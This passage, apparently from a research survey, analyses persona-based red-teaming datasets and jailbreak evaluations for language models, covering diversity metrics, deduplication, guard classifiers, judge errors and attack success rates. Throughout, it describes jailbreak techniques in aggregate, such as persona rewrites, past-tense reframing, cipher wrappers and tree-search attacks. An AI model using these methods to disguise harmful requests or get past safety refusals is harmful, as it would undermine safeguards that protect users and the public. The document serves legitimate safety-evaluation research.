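A file of 10,000 characters that compresses to 4,000 has a compression ratio of 2.5. A higher ratio means more repetition, although *SPA* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to models, describes a higher value of its compression ratio as meaning less repetition.

Kambhatla and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that models wrote using personas from Persona Hub with two sets that people wrote. The persona-based sets had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human sets, and also did worse on all the other measures. Even with personas, the model-written instructions were less varied than the human ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personas, because it has no set that a model wrote without them.

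Their other experiment did isolate the persona. Two models answered 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with a detailed persona from Persona Hub, or with only the opening of its description, such as "a PR manager". In half the conditions, the prompt also limited the answer to about the length of a human one. The compression ratios were:

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
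| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |
| Short persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |

Personas reduced repetition slightly in both models. For Llama, limiting the length helped more than three times as much as adding a persona, while for DeepSeek the two had similar effects. The level of detail in the persona descriptions made no noticeable difference. Without a length limit, personas made Llama worse on one measure, the repetition of four-word phrases across answers.

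Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical variety only in larger models. TRIDENT's generator has 8 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of the smaller model in the table, so personas may have added little to its lexical variety. They also found that longer, more detailed writing prompts led to more similar answers with detailed and short personas, apparently because the instructions influenced the answers more than the persona description did. Ge and colleagues similarly found that requiring a topic makes the output of different personas more alike.

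Other studies are more favourable. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and others in which rewriting mathematics questions with personas made the text more varied. Paglieri and colleagues compared personas from their evolved generators with several baselines, including one that gave the model only a name to play. The evolved personas led to more varied text in a conflict-resolution task and in comedy writing, though they note that embedding-based measurements of open-ended text are noisy.

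Moon and colleagues show that the variety of answers depends on which personas a team uses. For the unusual-uses task, they measured variety as the volume that the answers span in embedding space. It was 1.42 without personas and 1.54 with five random ones, with overlapping margins of error. Five personas from an evolutionary search for unusual descriptions raised it to 2.53. A more elaborate prompt that asked for creativity, without a persona, reached about 5.2, but the ideas were less useful.

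Random personas helped more on a set of open-ended questions. The average similarity between answers fell from 0.946 to 0.864, which more than doubles the average distance. Some of this drop could come from remarks about the persona in the answers. Moon and colleagues mention removing such remarks for one version of their search, but not for the final measurements.

They also used the Vendi score to estimate how many different personas their pool contained. The score applies the entropy formula to a table of similarities and returns an effective number of distinct items. For example, two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.6 count as 1.65 texts. The pool of 997 personas, drawn indirectly from Persona Hub, scored 10.4. The score falls whenever all the descriptions have something in common, so this doesn't literally mean the pool had ten kinds of people. It is still a reason not to treat the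 size of a persona collection as a measure of its variety.

### Removing duplicates by meaning

A filter based on embeddings could remove "Which character turns out to be the thief?" as a repeat of "Who took the necklace?" *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, uses this method because its prompts often share a sentence pattern but differ in important details, so filtering by word overlap would have deleted many of them.

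Comparing two stored embeddings is much faster than computing BLEU, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the dataset's size. *Fine-T2I* kept more than 5.5 million prompts, too many to compare every pair, so it first divided them into 128 groups and looked for duplicates within each. A second pass found duplicates that had ended up in different groups. With 128 equal groups, the first pass over TRIDENT-CORE would take about 2.7 million comparisons instead of 346 million.

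Requests with similar embeddings can still differ. Two sorting problems, for example, may have different constraints. The pipeline in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) therefore uses a fast search to find each task's nearest neighbours, flags pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90, and has a language model decide whether the two tasks are the same. It then groups the confirmed duplicates and keeps one from each group.

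Grouping avoids the dependence on order in TRIDENT's filter, but it can put instructions together that aren't duplicates of each other. If A duplicates B and B duplicates C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C differ.

No similarity threshold suits every dataset. *SieveIVF* (2026), which describes deduplication for the training data of Tencent's Hunyuan models, treats the embedding model and the threshold as choices for each application. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) also lists imperfect embeddings among its limitations, even though it used EmbeddingGemma, which many leading laboratories use to explore their data. For red-teaming, a team could have people read a few hundred pairs of instructions with similarities near the proposed threshold and count how many pairs contain the same request.

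### A sequence of checks

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, offers separate methods for removing exact copies, near-copies in wording and examples with similar meaning. A red-teaming dataset also needs a check for templates. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) finds these by replacing each word with a part-of-speech tag and counting recurring sequences of four to eight tags. "Who took the necklace" and "Who wrote the letter" therefore both become pronoun, verb, article, noun.

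Before any of these checks, the team should separate each request from its persona sentence and any jailbreak wrapper. Otherwise the introductions will hide repeated requests and the wrappers will make different requests look alike. The checks could then run in this order:

| Check | Method | What to do with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Ignore capitals and punctuation, then compare | Delete all but one |
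| Repeated wording | BLEU or another overlap score, with a published threshold | Pass the pair to the check for meaning |
| Repeated meaning | Search for the nearest embeddings, then have a model or a person compare the requests | Group the requests and keep one, or label the rest as variants |
| Repeated templates | Count recurring sequences of parts of speech | Limit how many instructions may use one template |

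Overlap in wording alone should not be a reason to delete an instruction, because that rule could remove the question about the author's address. Instructions that repeat a meaning don't always need to be deleted either, since several wordings of one request can test whether a model refuses it reliably, as long as they are counted as one intent.

After removing duplicates, the team can measure how varied the remaining instructions are. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends the compression ratio, the repetition of long n-grams and Self-BLEU, because the three measure largely different things. It also recommends always reporting text length. Comparisons between datasets need equal numbers of instructions of similar length. *SPA* cuts every text to exactly 100 words and discards shorter ones, but most red-teaming instructions would need a much lower limit.

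The distance in meaning from each instruction to its nearest neighbour is a better measure of repetition than the average distance between all pairs. In a dataset of 500 distinct instructions and one copy of each, every nearest-neighbour distance would be zero, but the average would be almost the same as without the copies.

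## Checking that instructions are harmful and correctly judged

Besides variety, a red-teaming dataset needs requests that could lead to harm and a judge that can distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. A thousand unrelated questions about cooking and football would score well on measures of variety but would not test whether a model gives harmful replies.

### Four separate questions

In the bookshop test, where the chatbot must not reveal endings, a tester can ask four things about an exchange:

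- Is the request harmful? "Who took the necklace?" asks for a spoiler, while "Which chapter is the longest?" does not.
- Is it clear and answerable? "Tell me how it ends" asks for a spoiler, but the chatbot can't give one without knowing which book the customer means.
- Is the response harmful? An innocent question about the gardener's first scene can still draw a reply that gives him away.
- Does the judge agree with people? A judge might flag every reply that mentions the gardener, even where no reader would see a spoiler.

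TRIDENT and AutoRed use different checks for each:

| Question | TRIDENT | AutoRed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | Llama Guard 3 reads each instruction, and the filter keeps the unsafe ones | No check during selection; Llama Guard 2 and eight large models classified the finished instructions |
| Is it clear and answerable? | Three people rated language and logic in a small sample, as part of a combined score | No check, though the prompt demands one-line questions |
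| Is the response harmful? | GPT-4o-mini scores it from 1 to 5 | Llama Guard 2 labels it safe or unsafe; the verifier predicts those labels from the instruction |
| Does the judge agree with people? | Three people also scored responses | Three experts labelled 200 items |

TRIDENT therefore selects instructions that look harmful, while AutoRed selects instructions that get harmful-looking replies. When Diao and colleagues ran Llama Guard 2 on AutoRed's finished instructions, it labelled only 17.8% of the Hard set and 17.6% of the Medium set unsafe. TRIDENT's filter uses a newer version of the classifier, but if that version behaves similarly, the filter would discard more than four-fifths of AutoRed's instructions.

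A guard filter also lets in some harmless requests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but also 6.4% of benign clinical ones. Another classifier, ShieldGemma, blocked only 1.3% of the benign ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that sometimes flagged prompts for a jailbreak-style opening even when the request that followed was benign. A filter therefore works better before a team adds attack tactics than after.

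Neither pipeline automatically checks whether a request is answerable, which matters most for disguised requests. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) sent 100 encoded requests to a small Qwen model. The reference judge classed 99 of the replies as non-refusals but none as compliance. The success rate is therefore 99% if success means not refusing, and 0% if it means giving the harmful information.

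### Success rates of 0% and 82%

Wu and colleagues sent the plain TRIDENT-CORE instructions and the TRIDENT-EDGE versions, with their added jailbreak tactics, to seven models.

| Target model | TRIDENT-CORE | TRIDENT-EDGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 1% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 79% |
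| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 83% |

AutoRed-Hard, which uses no cipher or code wrapper, succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. At least three differences contribute to the gap.

TRIDENT-CORE's requests mostly state the harm, while AutoRed's mostly imply it. Diao and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark of 313 explicit, mostly handwritten requests, with the same judge and the same eight target models. These requests succeeded between 0% and 7.7% of the time, and 1.3% on GPT-4o, so explicit requests usually fail under AutoRed's judge too. *Intent Laundering* likewise found that refusals in ten models depended heavily on openly incriminating words.

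The definitions of success also differ. Wu and colleagues count a reply as a success only if GPT-4o-mini gives it a 5, the top harm score. In one row of the table, GPT-4o-mini also judged its own replies. Diao and colleagues count any reply that Llama Guard 2 labels unsafe. A stricter cutoff can lower the success rate severalfold. Of the replies that Wan and colleagues scored on a five-point scale, 4.6% counted as successes with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

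Selection probably matters most. Diao and colleagues report the verifier's scores for a sample of 100,000 persona-based instructions, and separately the success rate against GPT-4o at each score. Together these give a rough estimate of how AutoRed would do with no selection at all:

| Verifier score | Share of the 100,000 | Success rate on GPT-4o | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.56% | 0.6% | 0.53% |
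| 1 | 10.10% | 4.7% | 0.48% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.96% | 37% to 53% | 0.40% |
| 5 or 6 | 0.37% | 78% to 82% | 0.29% |
| All | 100% | | 1.7% |

AutoRed's instructions would therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time before selection, close to the rate for StrongREJECT's explicit requests. TRIDENT-CORE was also filtered, but its filter selected harmful requests regardless of whether they worked.

Selection also likely explains much of TRIDENT-EDGE's success, because a rewritten instruction entered the set only if it had already worked on Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues credit the mixture of tactics, but each instruction uses one of six methods, picked at random, so a mixture alone should succeed about as often as the six do on average. Against GPT-4o-mini, the separate methods succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time, with an average of about 7%, while TRIDENT-EDGE succeeded 32% of the time.

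### Hidden harm or harmless questions

A high success rate means little if the "successes" are harmless, and AutoRed's two published examples leave room for doubt.

The satellite engineer's question comes from the Hard set. The published part of GPT-4o's list of weaknesses doesn't name a specific satellite or describe how to attack one.

In the Medium set, the dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics for a dog's infection. DeepSeek suggested colloidal silver and manuka honey, and told the owner to consult a vet and not to attempt a diagnosis alone. The dog could go without proper treatment. An "unsafe" label is defensible under Llama Guard's category for specialised advice, but the problem would be poor advice, not misuse.

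Diao and colleagues also asked each model whether an instruction could trigger a risky response, without having it answer the instruction. They call the share of "yes" answers the harmful prompt recognition rate.

| Model | Hard: success | Hard: recognised as risky | Medium: success | Medium: recognised as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 42% | 29% | 74% |
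| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 19% | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 64% | 17% | 49% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 16% | 69% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 16% | 75% | 36% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75% | 15% | 66% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 84% | 8% | 82% | 10% |

For StrongREJECT's explicit requests, every model's recognition rate was above 99%.

Diao and colleagues conclude that most models miss the hidden harm in AutoRed's instructions because a professional role and a realistic technical setting make a dangerous question look legitimate. They argue that GPT-4o can detect the harm when classification is its only task but misses it when writing an answer.

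Alternatively, many of the instructions may be benign. In that case, DeepSeek's classification of 92% of the Hard set as harmless would be correct, and many of the judge's "unsafe" labels on the answers would be wrong.

Low recognition fits both readings, and so does the lower recognition of the Hard set, since models may answer a question more readily either because its harm is well hidden or because it has none. GPT-4o's figures are more informative. It recognised 70% of the Hard instructions and gave "unsafe" answers to 82%, so it must have done both for at least 52% of the set. For the Medium set, the overlap is at least 68%. A disguise alone does not explain these cases, because GPT-4o could detect a risk and answered anyway. Perhaps it did lose track of the risk while answering, or the risk was too small to justify a refusal.

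The wording of the recognition prompt makes it easy to answer "yes", because many medical or engineering questions could lead to a risky reply. Diao and colleagues report no control with ordinary questions from the same personas. If GPT-4o also said "yes" to half of a pharmacist's everyday questions, its 70% would be much less impressive.

Benign items have appeared in a set of "harmful" prompts before. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, 31% to 52% of which had succeeded without any attack. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

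Neither reply looks very dangerous, which suggests that some of AutoRed may be benign, but two examples are too few to show what share. To test this directly, vets could judge whether each answer about animals would make harm more likely, and security engineers could do the same for each answer about satellites.

### What the accuracy figures cover

Diao and colleagues tested the verifier on 2,000 instructions, treating a score above 3 as a positive. They report its precision:

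precision = correct positives / all predicted positives

Precision was 0.68, so of every 100 instructions that the verifier scored above 3, about 32 belonged at 3 or below. The paper attributes most of the errors to the vague boundary between 3 and 4. The datasets include only instructions scored 5 or 6. The paper gives no separate precision for those scores, but the high success rates on new models suggest that they are more reliable. It also does not report recall, so we don't know how many effective instructions the verifier rejected.

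The correct answers in this test came from Llama Guard 2's verdicts on replies from the six small target models, so even a verifier that matched them perfectly would reproduce Llama Guard 2's mistakes. Requiring unsafe replies from at least five of the six models removes random errors but not consistent ones. If Llama Guard 2 flags every answer about replacing antibiotics, it will flag all six replies, and the dog owner's question will get the highest score.

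To check the judge itself, Diao and colleagues had three experts label 200 random AutoRed items and took the majority view. They report the F1 score, which counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + false alarms + misses)

Llama Guard 2 scored 0.83, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.77, Claude at 0.73 and three Qwen models at 0.26 to 0.41. The paper is unclear about whether the experts rated instructions or replies, which affects what the 0.83 means.

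If the experts rated instructions, the F1 of 0.83 supports the rival reading. Llama Guard 2 classifies about 18% of AutoRed's instructions as unsafe, and an F1 that high is possible only if the experts rated roughly 13% to 25% as unsafe. They would then have rated at least three-quarters of the instructions as safe.

If they rated replies, the result depends on what share were harmful, which the paper does not give. If 80% were, a judge that labelled every reply harmful would have an F1 of 0.89 and beat Llama Guard 2.

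In both cases, the experts followed Llama Guard's own guidelines, so the test shows how well the classifier applies its list of hazards. It doesn't show whether a reply that violates the guidelines, such as the one about manuka honey, would hurt anyone.

### TRIDENT's human ratings

Wu and colleagues had three language-processing professionals rate 50 instructions from each of seven datasets without knowing which dataset each came from. TRIDENT did best, with 48 of its 50 instructions scoring 4 or 5, compared with 28 for WildBreak and 19 for AttaQ.

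The scale combines several qualities in one number. A 5 requires an extremely malicious instruction, a response that avoids the harm and offers innovative solutions, perfect language and rigorous logic. A 1 covers unclear intent, unhelpful responses and chaotic language. The satellite engineer's question would be hard to score because its intent is unclear but its language is fine. A high score could also mainly reflect the response, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in TRIDENT's case, rather than the instruction.

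Wu and colleagues conclude from these ratings that the instructions are diverse, but the scale does not include diversity, and a rater who scores one item at a time can't observe it. The table's caption names TRIDENT-CORE while the row is labeled TRIDENT-EDGE, so it is unclear which dataset the raters saw. The paper does not report how often the raters agreed or how their scores were combined.

A second exercise is more useful, because people scored the same kind of responses as the GPT-4o-mini judge. For Llama 3.1 8B before any safety fine-tuning, the success rates were:

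| Test set | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 16% |
| XSTest, with past-tense rewriting | 41% | 32% |
| AdvBench, with persona modulation | 44% | 37% |
| Instructions from four older datasets | 18% | 19% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 18% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 30% |
| Instructions from TRIDENT-EDGE | 85% | 41% |

Wu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent. The results do agree in six rows, but on TRIDENT-EDGE the judge counted twice as many successes as the human evaluators did. If the same ratio held for Mistral 7B, its 83% success rate would be about 40% by human count. The evaluators still gave the TRIDENT-EDGE responses an average harm score of 3.61 out of 5, so they saw some harm in many replies that scored below the maximum.

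### Audits of judges

StrongREJECT was partly a response to this problem. Its full title refers to "empty jailbreaks", where a model stops refusing but gives the attacker nothing useful. It came with its own judge so that different studies could use the same standard.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of that judge. It ran five kinds of attack on four open models, kept the replies that the judge flagged, and had people label 6,642 of them. The paper lists 1,437 replies as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), so the percentages are swapped relative to the counts. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that labels become rarer as the harm level rises. If so, only about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful.

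Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, then did little better than chance on a balanced subset. This test is harder than normal use because one judge had already flagged every reply in it, rightly or wrongly, and it contained no plain refusals. But red-teamers often search for such replies. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps whatever a judge flags, so even rare false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts.

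Wan and colleagues looked at complete sets of replies instead. They applied eight evaluators to 1,040 replies, 48 of which a human annotator considered successful attacks. The evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 replies, almost all of them failures. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. Llama Guard 3 found 45 successes but added 20 false alarms, while the HarmBench classifier added only 6 but found just 27. A judge can therefore look accurate overall because most replies are obvious refusals, and still do poorly on the cases that determine the success rate. (There was only one annotator, and the Llama Guard prompt left out the official list of hazards.)

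Judges can also miss harm. Bin Safi gave eight judges the same 900 replies and four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B labelled no replies as compliance, yet its labels matched the reference judge's on 78% of replies because most were refusals. It and other small models often labelled harmful answers as evasion when the answers were written as fiction or history. TRIDENT-EDGE includes past-tense rewrites, so a small judge might understate its success, whereas GPT-4o-mini appears to have overstated it.

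Human labels are the usual standard for these comparisons, but people also find some replies hard to classify. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies, many of them chosen because automatic judges disagreed on them. After the raters discussed their differences, they still considered 108 replies ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear ones, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. Wording can also sway people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point differences in harm ratings between prompts with the same meaning. Language models applying a written safety policy are also sensitive to wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), cosmetic rewrites of the policy changed the verdicts about as much as substantive changes did.

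### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second is that each rate validly measures its quantity.

Differences in the number of attempts often violate the coherence condition. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while the older one had a single reply per request. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a set of unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study with one attempt per request had reported 31% for the same requests and model.

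Judge errors threaten validity even when everything else matches. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = (share of harmful replies flagged) × α + (share of safe replies flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose two chatbots each reveal an ending in half of all attempts, so α is 0.5 for both. The judge flags 76% of the first chatbot's spoilers and 16% of its safe replies, which gives a measured rate of 46%. The second chatbot writes longer, chattier replies, and the judge flags 90% of its spoilers and 30% of its safe replies, which gives 60%. The second chatbot looks much less safe, even though the judge is right 80% of the time for both.

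TRIDENT-CORE's 0% and AutoRed-Hard's 82% fail both conditions. They come from different requests, targets, selection rules and definitions of success, so the gap does not show which method finds more dangerous weaknesses. The comparison of AutoRed with StrongREJECT is better because it uses one judge and the same target models. But AutoRed's instructions had already passed a selection based on that judge, and the judge's error rate may differ between an openly criminal request and an engineer's technical question.

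The brief that a team gives its generator can change the attack success rate. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model, the algorithm and the judge fixed and varied only the brief, using 45 versions and 22,500 attacks. Briefs with examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and briefs that defined the harm with lower ones. A team that adds personas and rewrites its brief at the same time can't tell which change raised the success rate.

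Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, report the judge's version, prompt and cutoff, check the judge against a small human-labelled sample, and consider reporting results from more than one judge. Bin Safi adds that researchers should publish how often each judge used each label, which takes no extra work and would reveal a judge that never labels a response as compliant. For persona-based datasets, it would also help to report the success rate before selection and to run the judge on answers to ordinary questions from the same personas. If Llama Guard flagged a third of the answers to vets' and engineers' routine questions, readers would know how far to discount AutoRed's 82%.

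## Experiments with and without a persona

AutoRed's 82% success rate comes from instructions that a model wrote with personas, so it can't show whether the personas helped. Testing that requires running the same pipeline with and without personas. AutoRed and PersonaTeaming both report this comparison, as does a paper from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin. In each case, adding personas also changed something else, such as the text in the prompt or the number of searches.

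### AutoRed: more top scores, fewer low ones

Diao and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions with AutoRed's personas and another 100,000 without them. AutoRed's verifier, which predicts how many of six small target models would give an unsafe reply, scored both sets:

| Verifier score | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 | 331 | 23 |
| 4 | 217 | 173 |
| 3 | 266 | 208 |
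| 2 | 478 | 727 |
| 1 | 10,102 | 22,359 |
| 0 | 88,564 | 76,507 |

AutoRed keeps only instructions that score 5 or 6. Generation with personas produced 373 of these, about 14 times the 26 produced without personas. Diao and colleagues conclude that personas make generation more efficient, which is fair if the scores are accurate and instructions scoring below 5 are discarded.

The result reverses at lower scores. Without personas, 23,493 instructions scored at least 1, about twice the 11,436 with personas. The average score was also higher without personas, at 0.25 against 0.15. The verifier's predicted success rate on the small targets averaged 4.2% without personas and 2.4% with them.

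Estimated from the GPT-4o success rates for each score, AutoRed's instructions have a success rate of about 1.7% before selection, compared with about 2.0% for those without personas. The second figure assumes that an instruction with a given score works equally well with or without a persona. The benefit of personas therefore depends on selection, and a team that sent every instruction to its target would probably gain nothing from personas.

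Diao and colleagues explain that without a persona the generator writes simple questions with little context. In their example, it asks directly how to start making something harmful, while the persona version has a hepatitis C researcher ask about treatments that most doctors don't accept. A blunt question might get past the weakest of six models but would rarely get past five of them. It is less clear that the researcher's question is harmful at all, and the dog owner's question raised the same doubt.

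The bigger problem is that the verifier learned only from instructions with personas, and its scoring prompt puts the persona before the question. Instructions without personas are therefore unlike its training data. It may have learned to associate certain occupations with high scores, a cue that direct instructions lack. If it wrongly gave low scores to only 347 of the direct instructions (0.35%), the two sets would tie at the top once those errors were corrected.

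Diao and colleagues could settle this with little extra work by sending the six targets the 399 top-scoring instructions and a few thousand low-scoring ones from each set.

Even with a perfect verifier, the comparison would not show whether the personas themselves made the difference. Each persona gives the generator a different prompt, whereas the direct instructions presumably came from a single repeated prompt. Diao and colleagues do not report that prompt or count the duplicates. Adding a random place or object to each prompt might have reduced the repetition just as well. If the direct prompt left out AutoRed's request for implicit and indirect questions, that alone could explain why the results were blunter.

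### PersonaTeaming on one target, then on six

In 2025, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the target to compare nine versions of their method. For their 2026 paper, they reused the GPT-4o results, added results for five more targets, and averaged them.

The baseline is RainbowPlus, the search method that PersonaTeaming extends. Four versions add one fixed persona each, and two add personas that a model generates during the search. Another two use generated personas without RainbowPlus's rewriting instructions. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and judged the replies in all experiments. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of rewrites that succeeded, and a higher diversity score means more varied wording.

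| Version | ASR, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | ASR, six targets | Diversity, six targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.153 | 0.60 |
| + political strategist | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| + historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.54 |
| + stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.53 |
| + yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.133 | 0.61 |
| + generated experts | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.223 | 0.63 |
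| + generated users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.67 |
| Generated experts alone | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.190 | 0.51 |
| Generated users alone | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.142 | 0.44 |

(The last column averages the separate results that the 2026 paper gives for each target. The averages printed in its summary table are 0.03 to 0.06 higher for the fixed personas and 0.09 higher for generated users alone, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

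On GPT-4o, all six versions of RainbowPlus with an added persona had a higher attack success rate than the baseline. Deng and colleagues made this a main finding of their 2025 paper, but it did not hold in the larger test, where the two versions with fixed ordinary-user personas had a lower average success rate across six targets than the baseline.

Expert personas again raised the attack success rate (ASR) more than user personas did. The historical revisionist, a Russian historian who challenges Western accounts of the Cold War, had the highest average ASR, 68% above the baseline, but his rewrites were less varied. Generated experts had an average ASR 46% above the baseline, and their rewrites were slightly more varied. Generated users produced the most varied wording but almost no gain in ASR.

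The averages hide large differences between targets:

| Target | Baseline | Revisionist | Strategist | Generated experts | Mother | Yoga instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
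| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The revisionist added 0.17 on GPT-4o but only 0.03 on each Gemini model. The strategist added between 0.04 and 0.07 on every model. Generated experts made no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Neither fixed ordinary-user persona beat the baseline on the three smaller targets (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The only gains were on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, and they were 0.02 at most. These results contradict Deng and colleagues' claim that ordinary-user personas work on smaller models and lose their effect on more robust ones.

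### How large a difference has to be

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. The usual measure of uncertainty for a success rate is its standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a success rate p over n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). On GPT-4o, each version ran for 200 rounds of ten rewrites. If the Gemini runs were the same size and all 2,000 rewrites were independent, a rate of 0.19 would have a standard error of 0.009, and the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 0.012. A gain of 0.03 would then be hard to attribute to chance.

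The ten rewrites in a round have the same parent, so their results may not be independent. If they were, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.11 would give at least one success in 69% of rounds. On GPT-4o, only 44% of the baseline's rounds had one. Either rewrites from the same round tended to succeed or fail together, or the similarity filter removed many before they reached the target model. In both cases, the experiment provides less independent evidence than 2,000 rewrites would suggest.

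If every round counts as one observation, n is 200 and the standard error of a difference rises to about 0.04. The revisionist's gain of 0.17 on GPT-4o is still more than four standard errors. His gain of 0.03 on Gemini and most of the losses for ordinary users are not distinguishable from zero. Deng and colleagues give one result per version and target, so repeated runs would be the simplest way to measure how much the figures vary.

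A high ASR can also come from repetition. On Qwen2.5 72B, generated users without RainbowPlus's instructions succeeded 21% of the time, twice the baseline rate. But those rewrites had a diversity score of 0.10, compared with 0.62 for the baseline, so the successes were largely repeats of the same few attacks.

### Why the experts did better

Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and goals raise the success rate, while details such as age, job and family increase variety. The averages are consistent with this, but the two types of persona also differ in other ways.

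The expert profiles list skills for causing harm. The strategist's skills include psychological manipulation and spreading misinformation, while the mother's interests include meal planning and crafts. The strategist's profile therefore gives the generator a short list of methods as well as a persona. Deleting the skills and keeping the motive would separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the persona.

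The prompts that generate personas also differ in wording. The expert prompt specifies a persona who would be effective at writing "harmful variations" of the seed, while the user prompt specifies "interesting variations". Generated experts might have done better because of the word "harmful", and generated users might have produced more variety because of the word "interesting".

The revisionist persona may work mainly by making the generator use one successful style in every round. It tends to move requests into the past, and historical scenarios were already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. Words such as "historical" and "era" were also among the most distinctive in the baseline's successful attacks. Deng and colleagues argue that the persona covers a wider range than the style does. Running RainbowPlus with the historical style every time and no persona would test whether the persona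 adds anything beyond the style.

With only two fixed personas of each type, any of these differences could explain the result. Profile length probably does not explain it, since the mother's profile is longer than either expert's.

### PCAP: six personas and six searches

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) tested personas separately from advice on how to write an attack. Their method, PCAP, builds on an existing search method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).

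For each harmful goal, TAP's generator writes three variants of every current prompt. A filter drops variants that stray from the goal, the target answers the rest, and a judge scores the answers. The ten best prompts go into the next round. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if an answer gets the top score.

PCAP runs six of these searches in parallel. Each search gets its own persona, a version of the goal reworded to suit that persona, and two "strategy cards", which describe ways of writing the prompt. The model that creates the personas writes one well-meaning character and one of doubtful morals each time, and PCAP discards the well-meaning one. Its results therefore come from the morally doubtful characters and are little evidence about ordinary users.

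GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was both the target and the judge. Each method ran three times on 50 goals. ASR here is the share of goals for which a search found at least one successful prompt, so it can't be compared with PersonaTeaming's share of successful rewrites.

Morasso and colleagues then added the strategy cards and the personas to TAP separately, with two generators:

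| | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with TAP | 57.7% | 88.7% |
| Rise with strategy cards only | 34.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Rise with both | 39.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Successful prompts per goal with TAP | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Rise with personas only | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| Rise with both | 2.26 | 0.93 |

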